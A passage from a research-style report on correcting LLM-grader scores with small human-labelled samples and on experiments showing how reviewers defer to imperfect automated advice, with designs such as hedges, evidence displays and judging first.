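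It also examines when the corrected score beats a count of the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected score did not beat the count with any of the seven judges tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. It did beat the count with GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers. The tuned method carries less risk because the weight it gives a useless grader falls toward zero.

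### Which labels will do

The 200 labels have to come from a random sample. If people label only flagged outputs, about 30% turn out to be violations, the average difference is −70 points, and plain prediction-powered inference gives an impossible failure rate of −57%. If people label whichever transcripts looked interesting, the estimate will also be wrong but may look reasonable.

The sample can still favor some outputs, as long as the team knows each output's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. In the example, the team could label 100 random flagged outputs and 100 random unflagged ones, then average the two violation rates with weights of 13.5% and 86.5%. The standard error falls to about 1.1 points, which would take 380 labels without the grader. This is a much better use of the grader than tuning λ on a uniform sample. However, 100 unflagged outputs would contain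 only about one violation, so the usual interval formulas are unreliable and the team should probably label more unflagged outputs.

Labelers also need to work without seeing the grader's output, or their labels will share its errors and hide part of the bias. A team can't use the same labels both to improve the grader's prompt and to correct its scores, because prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader is independent of the labeled data. A prompt adjusted to fit the 200 labeled outputs will look more accurate on them than it is on other outputs.

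All of the corrections treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, and the labelers catch 90% of violations but wrongly mark 2% of acceptable outputs as violations. Their labels would give a failure rate of 6.4%, and every method that relies on them would converge to 6.4%, however many labels the team buys.

The problem is worse when there is no single right answer. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a text is toxic, and a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for this ambiguity. The paper concludes that the problem also casts doubt on prediction-powered inference,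 which treats one human rating per item as correct. This matters little for a question such as whether an agent deleted a file. For helpfulness or tone, the team should decide in advance whose judgment the estimate should match.

### When the model or the grader changes

Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.90 on the first and 0.95 on the second. It will flag 13.5% of the first model's outputs and 8.75% of the second's, so the second looks much safer. This gap could arise because the grader favors its own model family, or because one model's harmless outputs resemble violations.

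Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the first model makes the comparison worse. The first model's estimated failure rate is correct at 5%, but the second's is −1.8%, and the false difference grows from 4.75 points to 6.8. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides the false difference by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a grader with a J of 0.1 would magnify it tenfold.

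Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Mistral Large, as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The tuned method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

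Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or the difference is large. These checks can expose a bad comparison, but a comparison can pass them and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

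Reusing the grader's old error rates can be reasonable if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a new version of the model fails 10% of the time and the grader flags 17% of its outputs. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates correctly gives 10%. With the old labels, plain prediction-powered inference gives 8.5%, and the tuned version gives about 6% because it relies mostly on labels from the old model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

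The argument works only if the new model fails more often in the same ways. A judge's error rates can vary a good deal between datasets, as they did for the judge of AI agents with a memory. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs. But without some human labels on the new model's outputs, a team can't tell whether the old rates still apply. Once it has a reasonable number of these labels, it can use the tuned method and no longer needs the old rates.

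Changes to the grader have the same effect. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, treat a judge as the combination of a model checkpoint, chat template, scoring instructions, decoding settings, the program that reads its answers and the software that runs it, so changing any of these makes a new judge. In one of their tests, on 102 pairs of answers, the same model picked the better answer 82% of the time with neutral instructions and 59% with strict ones. A team that changes only the grader can keep its human labels and run the new grader on the outputs already labeled, but if the evaluated model changes, people have to label a new sample.

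## Experiments on people given unreliable automated advice

Statistical corrections can fix an average, but they don't help someone decide whether to believe a grader's verdict on a single text. Psychologists have studied that decision for decades with pilots, ship navigators and doctors. In a typical experiment, participants look for aircraft on a collision course or tumors in an X-ray with the help of an automated aid, which the researchers make wrong in a known share of cases.

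### The 70% crossover

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 data points from 20 studies of this kind. Each point paired an aid's reliability (the share of cases it got right) with the change in performance compared with having no aid. The benefit rose linearly with reliability and was zero at about 0.70. Below that, people with an aid did worse on average than people without one.

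According to the summary in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), people depend on an automated aid less as its reliability falls, but they may go on depending on it when they would do better alone. Someone who reasoned perfectly would ignore the aid in that case, so it would never make them do worse. Wickens and Dixon compared continuing to depend on a poor aid to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver," according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). A hard task makes people doubt themselves, so they keep using the aid even when their own judgment is better. But Pharmer and colleagues' own participants followed a ship-steering aid less often on hard problems, because the aid made more errors there and lost their trust. A reviewer who never learns the right answers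 would not have such errors as a warning.

Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when participants were busy with a second task. Checking the raw evidence takes attention, which a busy person can save by accepting the aid's output. Doing so can be reasonable. In Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), participants looked for threats in images with the help of an alarm while also doing a tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats to give more attention to the tracking. Judged only by the number of missed threats, that trade-off would look like blind trust in the alarm.

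The 0.70 figure is an average over particular tasks and participants, and it doesn't carry over to a grader whose users are better or worse at the task. A reviewer who copies the grader on randomly chosen cases and judges the rest alone benefits only if the grader is more accurate than the reviewer. A grader that is right 75% of the time would help a contractor who is right 60% of the time and hurt an expert who is right 90% of the time. Reviewers who can sometimes tell when the grader is wrong could benefit from one somewhat less accurate than they are. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, which is consistent with this pattern. Biased output cut the gains sharply.

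Reliability is also a poor measure when violations are rare. The grader in the earlier example is well above the crossover, yet most of its flags are wrong. A fairer comparison uses d′, which measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case, regardless of how common each is. Wickens and Colcombe equate a reliability of about 0.75 with a d′ of 1.35. The example grader has a d′ of about 2.1. In half of the Chatbot Arena tests by Chen, Lu and colleagues, the judge's d′ was about 0.35, assuming its sensitivity and specificity were equal.

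### Where people look

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should. They attributed both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring the system. A person with automation bias may never look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

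*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. But it compared the readers with themselves unaided, which few of these experiments do, so the prompts probably caused the additional missed cancers, which are errors of omission.

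Schuler's meta-analysis found that as alarms and all-clear signals became more trustworthy, people followed them more and cross-checked them less. A team that improves its grader from poor to fair should therefore expect to lose some of the gain because reviewers will read less carefully.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard system for categorizing breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was a simulation with deliberate errors. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

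| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82% | 46% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, still misgraded more than half of the images for which they received wrong advice. Experience helped most against suggested grades that were too high. For these, the study's index of bias was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

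The opening run of correct suggestions was meant to make the system credible before it began to fail. Every radiologist saw that run, so the experiment can't show how much of the later deference it caused. Teams often start with a new grader in the same way, by trying it on a handful of transcripts. A grader that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of grading ten in a row correctly, and one that is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance. Those chances are higher if someone picks clear-cut transcripts for the demonstration.

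The fall from 80% to 20% is the difference between accuracy with correct advice and accuracy with incorrect advice. The experiment did not record how the radiologists did without advice, so quoting the fall as the harm done by bad advice, as people often do, overstates what was measured. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%, which is also Wickens and Dixon's crossover. If the rates in the table hold for those 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced about 71%. So the inexperienced radiologists did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, and the suggestions helped them only if they would have scored below 62% alone.

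Sánchez objects that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The difference in error rates is a good reason not to apply the numbers to hospitals, but it is a weaker objection for unvalidated graders. OpenAI's GDPval grader, for instance, agreed with experts only 66% of the time. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Much of the effect may therefore come from how people take advice in general, and a team would not avoid that part by using an unreliable human grader instead.

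### Physicians and language models

A language model can argue for its verdict, which might make a wrong verdict more persuasive. A randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

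Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

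The trial had no group without recommendations, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a large effect remained after 20 hours of training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached without AI.

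*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most informative design, though it has an author from the company that makes the AI assistant it tested. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could submit up to three diagnoses per patient. In a random selection of the consultations, the doctors saw the assistant's suggestions as they talked. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background without showing them its suggestions. The correct diagnosis was on the doctor's list in 74.6% of the assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others.

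When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. The 17-point difference suggests that doctors deferred to bad advice, though with so few cases it could be chance (the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19). Without the comparison, readers might have blamed the assistant for the whole 55.8%, when doctors would have made most of those mistakes on their own. Hard cases mislead doctors and models alike. This overlap in errors makes advice less useful in theory, and it also makes a reviewer's agreement with a grader weak evidence that either is right.

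### Good advice that people ignore

Many experiments find the opposite fault, that people reject advice they should follow. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants steered a ship away from collisions with an aid that was right 87% of the time. They followed it 71% of the time, and when they did, the ships passed each other at more than twice the distance. If participants had rejected 29% of the advice at random, they would have turned the right way in about 66% of cases, compared with 87% if they had always followed it. They were more selective than that, but not in a helpful way. They followed 89% of the recommendations that agreed with a steering rule they had just learned and only 63% of those that broke it, even though an aid is most useful when it detects that a simple rule doesn't apply.

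McCarley (2020) gave participants an aid with a d′ of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if misses and false alarms are equally likely. The aid also reported its certainty. Person and aid together still performed close to the level of the worst model McCarley used for comparison, and less efficiently than two people working together. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people underestimate aids that are good but imperfect, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and react strongly to the first error. In one of the cited studies, participants who were correctly told that an aid was right 75% of the time still thought it was less accurate than that.

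Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The 50% aid, which was no better than guessing, made participants slower than having no aid. The experiment probably understates deference to the better aid, because the researchers dropped 4 of the 36 participants for getting most of the hard items wrong whenever that aid was wrong. They took this as a sign of disengagement, but a person who trusted the aid completely would make the same errors.

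Doctors can also give too little weight to advice from language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, with half of the physicians given access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would have scored much higher if they had deferred heavily to GPT-4, but the trial did not measure why they didn't defer more. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find some aversion to algorithmic advice, and that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

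These results don't really conflict with the mammogram experiment. People who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. They look too trusting in an experiment that counts the first error and too skeptical in one that counts the second. Making reviewers more suspicious of a grader would lead them to accept fewer wrong verdicts but reject more correct ones. To reduce both errors, they need a way to tell which verdicts are wrong.

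### False alarms

People's responses depend on the mix of errors as well as the number. False alarms make people less likely to act on an alarm, which researchers call compliance. Psychologists call this decline the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce what researchers call reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well because the alarm is silent.

Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a display of nearby aircraft. A collision alarm was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in 80 events. In another, it was more sensitive, with 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the more sensitive alarm, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false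 alarms to avoid misses.

That advice may not apply to graders that look for rare violations. Even the more sensitive alarm was right 72% of the time when it sounded, because more than half of the events were real conflicts. The example grader's flags are right only 30% of the time. Schuler's meta-analysis suggests that people will follow such flags much less and check them much more. The extra checking is welcome if reviewers have time to read every flagged transcript, but otherwise they may start to dismiss flags unread, including those that mark real violations.

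### A trial in working hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist, including a preliminary diagnosis. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone. To check whether specialists were copying the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of patients who had used it from the notes of those who hadn't. The classifier did little better than chance (an F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81). Notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment didn't differ significantly either.

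This is the best evidence that automation bias can be small in practice, but it may have missed deference to the chatbot's mistakes. When the specialists' notes contained a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. If the specialists would have reached most of those diagnoses anyway, copying the chatbot would barely have changed their notes. Comparing all the notes together would then hardly detect deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the cases the laboratory experiments examine. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report and then saw the patient themselves, whereas people who review AI transcripts often have no second source of evidence.

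### From cockpits and clinics to evaluation scores

Wrong evaluation scores probably mislead the people who read them, since wrong advice misled radiologists, physicians and students on very different tasks, and expertise reduced the effect without removing it. The size of the effect is much harder to predict from these experiments, because it depends on the reviewer's unaided skill, the grader's mix of errors and how busy the reviewer is.

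Several features of evaluation work should make deference worse than in the cockpit. A pilot in a simulator often finds out within seconds whether an alarm was true, and Schuler's participants used that feedback to adjust how far they followed each kind of signal. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such feedback. Many also have long queues, the condition in which complacency appears. A rating for sycophancy, unlike a mammogram, may have no correct category that other evidence can settle, so a reviewer has less to check the grader's number against.

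How easily a person can check the advice may matter more than any of these. Sánchez notes that AI has raised detection rates in large trials of mammography and colonoscopy, where it points to a spot that the doctor can inspect. In open-ended diagnosis, checking a conclusion takes about as much work as reaching it. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. If it is right, a red-teamer's finding that an agent deleted a file at a particular step is fairly safe to show early, because the reviewer can check the log, while a deception score of 0.7 for a 200-page transcript is much riskier because it is harder to check.

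Long use of automated advice may also make reviewers worse at working without it. Sánchez reports that doctors in four Polish endoscopy centers found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez warns that the comparison was not randomized and covered only the three months before and the three months after. If reviewers decline similarly, the independent labels collected late in a grader's trial period will be worse than the early ones.

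A team can measure how much its own reviewers defer to a grader by using the method of Cusacovich and colleagues: it shows the grader's verdict on a random half of the items, hides it on the other half, and compares how often reviewers make the same mistakes as the grader. To reliably detect a difference as large as that between 39% and 56%, the team would need about 130 wrong verdicts in each half. For a grader that misclassifies 10.5% of outputs, that means roughly 2,500 reviews, or far fewer if the team adds items it knows the grader gets wrong. Asking reviewers how much they trust the grader would not measure deference, since Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it.

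## Experiments on warning labels, displays and the order of viewing

Teams that release scores early usually label them "experimental" or "provisional", as OpenAI does with its GDPval grader. A label that appears on every output can't show which scores are wrong, so it can only lower reliance on all of them. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning on people who receive advice from AI systems, as well as different ways to display and time the advice.

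### Hedges and disclaimers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. A fictional AI search engine answered four correctly and four wrongly. One group never saw its answers, and another saw them without hedges. For the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

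Personal hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% with plain answers to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People without the AI scored 74.2%. In an exploratory breakdown, the gain from personal hedges came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, participants were right 33.0% of the time with plain answers, 47.8% with personal hedges and 64.7% without the AI, so personal hedges reversed a little under half of the accuracy loss from plain answers.

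Much of that harm probably occurred because people didn't check the AI's answers. Only 19% of the answers in the plain group drew on the participant's own internet search, compared with 93% in the group without AI. In the group with personal hedges, the figure was 23% when the AI's answer was unhedged and 34% when it was hedged.

Because the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people had been trusting it far too much. With a grader that is right 90% of the time, the same hedge could prevent fewer mistakes and might lead people to reject more correct grades. The word "provisional" on a dashboard is also closer to the impersonal hedge, which had the weaker effect.

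Small changes of wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the range is too wide to be chance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where a full answer with links followed each hedge, personal hedges reduced agreement with the AI only from 80.9% to 74.8%.

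*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a standing disclaimer, which is closer to what most teams would use. About 400 crowdworkers answered a question, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some questions came from the logic section of a law-school entrance test, and others asked how many beans were in a jar. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. When the advice on a logic question was wrong and differed from a person's first answer, people switched to it 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it. The reminder did not make them less willing to accept good advice.

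This is the best result for a plain disclaimer, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement in people's choices between good and bad advice had a p-value of 0.04, in an experiment with many comparisons. The improvement did not recur on the bean-counting questions, and the reminder did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from the experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Each participant also saw the reminder only four times, whereas a reviewer might see a "provisional" tag thousands of times and stop noticing it.

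Asking reviewers whether they take account of the label would not establish whether they do. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate on a five-point scale how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer and 3.12 for texts without one. This was a small exploratory survey, but it suggests that such self-reports are unreliable, because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in it.

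### Confidence scores and flags

A confidence score varies from one output to the next, so it could help people find incorrect outputs. That works only if low-confidence outputs are more likely to be wrong, which nobody has established for an evaluator that has not yet been validated.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested red and pink highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, people with the highlighting followed wrong advice 38% of the time, compared with 56% without it. They also followed right advice less often, 52% compared with 66%, although this second difference could be due to chance. They gained more confidence after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones. A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

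In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and others also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

Turning a score into a flag can have a larger effect than the score itself. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if that confidence was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

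| AI's confidence in the finding | Marked present, AI shown at once | Marked present, AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The AI's confidence is nearly the same in both rows, yet the jump between them is 28 points for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once and 15 for the others. The triangle probably caused the extra 13 points. A team that has to show an unvalidated score could reduce this influence by leaving out any pass-or-fail mark, since nobody has yet shown that the threshold is in the right place.

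### Showing how the advice was reached

A team can show readers how the evaluator arrived at a score instead of warning them about it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this on 193 people who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles. Its advice was correct on 65% of missions for half of the participants and on 90% for the rest.

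A "medium transparency" display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. A "high transparency" display also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score. Participants scored a hit if they accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate.

With medium transparency, the hit rate was about one standard deviation lower for the 65% aid than for the 90% aid (d = 1.06), but with high transparency it did not differ significantly between them. People with the high-transparency display also made their correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0.

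The fuller display did not stop people from following bad advice. People who had it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% aid but only 65% of those from the 90% aid, about the same as people with the medium display (67%). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the details less once the aid seemed dependable. The definition of a hit also favors the fuller display, because that display contained the figures participants needed to spot an inaccuracy.

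In that experiment, participants could check every step of the aid's arithmetic against a map. A language model's written reasoning is harder to check and may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without GPT-4's help. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Those who saw only its diagnosis were right 5.0 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

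Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their other results give this little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when asked to reason (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

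Of the formats compared, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worst. When the list's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the formats were wrong on different cases, but listing alternatives does not guarantee that people will consider them.

### A verdict or the passage that prompted it

A grader that flags a transcript for deception can show the reviewer the verdict, the passage that prompted it, or both. Cockpit designers face a similar choice between a command display, which shows the pilot what to do, and a status display, which shows the situation and leaves the decision to the pilot.

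Crocoll and Coury (1990) found that when automation was unreliable, people who saw a recommendation did markedly worse than people who saw only status information. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern with 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Accurate information of either kind helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and unfamiliar kinds of icing. Each group had only nine pilots, but the result makes sense, because someone given a wrong description still has to choose an action and may notice while choosing that something is wrong.

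More recent work with language models also supports showing the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was.

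In an early trial of the task, participants had no time limit and had to say whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people engage with the AI. A team that wants independent judgment should ask reviewers about the transcript rather than about the grader, and give them enough time.

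Evidence is less useful when people have to look for it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants opened an AI's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues also found that people used the documents less when the AI supplied a written explanation. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) note that simply including an explanation can increase reliance on advice, whether or not the advice warrants it. When a grader flags a transcript, the display should therefore open at the relevant passage and hide the grader's argument until the reviewer has decided.

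In this design, the evaluator still chooses the passage, and a reviewer who reads only that passage may miss an innocent explanation earlier in the text. Some scores, such as a rating for sycophancy across a long conversation, don't come from any single passage. An evaluator that misses a violation also has no passage to show.

### Judging first

Reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's output supply independent labels, and they may also rely less on the output afterwards.

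*To Trust or to Think* tested three designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. People had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once made the same mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people under the forcing designs (d = 0.36). People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw a wrong suggestion at once and 27% for those under the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore undid a little under half of the harm, as the personal hedge did.

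Forced reflection did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forced reflection lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If so, it is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, which could easily be true of an unvalidated grader.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the AI most did worse when it was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

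Experts may hold on to a first judgment much more firmly. The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues marked 71% of the AI's flagged findings as present if they saw the flags at once and 65% if they judged first. After seeing the flags, those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 entries, which amounted to 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists probably ignored some good advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%.

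Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's output took no longer than those who saw it at once, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But they found the output useful less often, for 17% of images compared with 36%. With so few participants, that difference could be chance (p = 0.11), but those who judged first also rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work.

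Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't stop everyone from adopting wrong advice. The crowdworkers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also answered first, yet without a disclaimer they switched to wrong advice on the logic questions more than half the time. Their first answers were right only 36% of the time, so they had little reason to stick with them. Judging first should work better with reviewers who know the subject than with contractors who are close to guessing.

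### Taking back a score

If a team discovers that its grader was faulty, it may want to withdraw scores that reviewers have already seen. Psychologists have found that information often keeps affecting people's judgments after it has been withdrawn. They call this the continued influence effect.

In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less if the correction supplied another cause.

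In an experiment published in 1975 that is closer to the case of a withdrawn score, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told students how well they had distinguished real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the results were invented. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students with low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which explained that first impressions tend to persist in this way, was much more effective.

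Neither experiment involved AI, so the size of the effect on reviewers is unknown. But a notice to "disregard earlier scores" is unlikely to be enough alone. The team should give the corrected score and explain what was wrong with the old one. It should also have someone who never saw the old score rejudge important items.

### Comparing the effects

The table shows how often people made the right decision with and without each measure. The experiments used different tasks and different definitions of a right decision, so small differences between rows mean little. The row for judging first covers findings on which radiologists rarely disagree.

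| Measure | Experiment | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hedge | Kim and colleagues | 33% → 48% | 89% → 90% |
| Standing disclaimer, logic questions | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 44% → 56% | 66% → 71% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words, logic questions | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 44% → 62% | 66% → 52% |
| Forced reflection | *To Trust or to Think* | 8% → 27% | about 72% → 67% |
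| Judging first, experts | Fogliato and colleagues | 62% → 66% | 96% → 94% |

Personal hedges and forced reflection have the strongest evidence because both experiments included people without AI and so measured how much harm remained, which was more than half in each. Judging before seeing the AI's output had only a small effect on experts' accuracy, but it is still worth using during validation because it produces independent labels. Showing the passage instead of the verdict is promising, though the direct comparisons come from small or old experiments on other tasks.

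A small "provisional" tag mainly documents a caveat and can't be relied on to change how reviewers use a score. It is still worth attaching because it makes it easier to notice when a provisional score starts being used as if it were validated.

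## Experiments in which earlier AI scores shape later judgments

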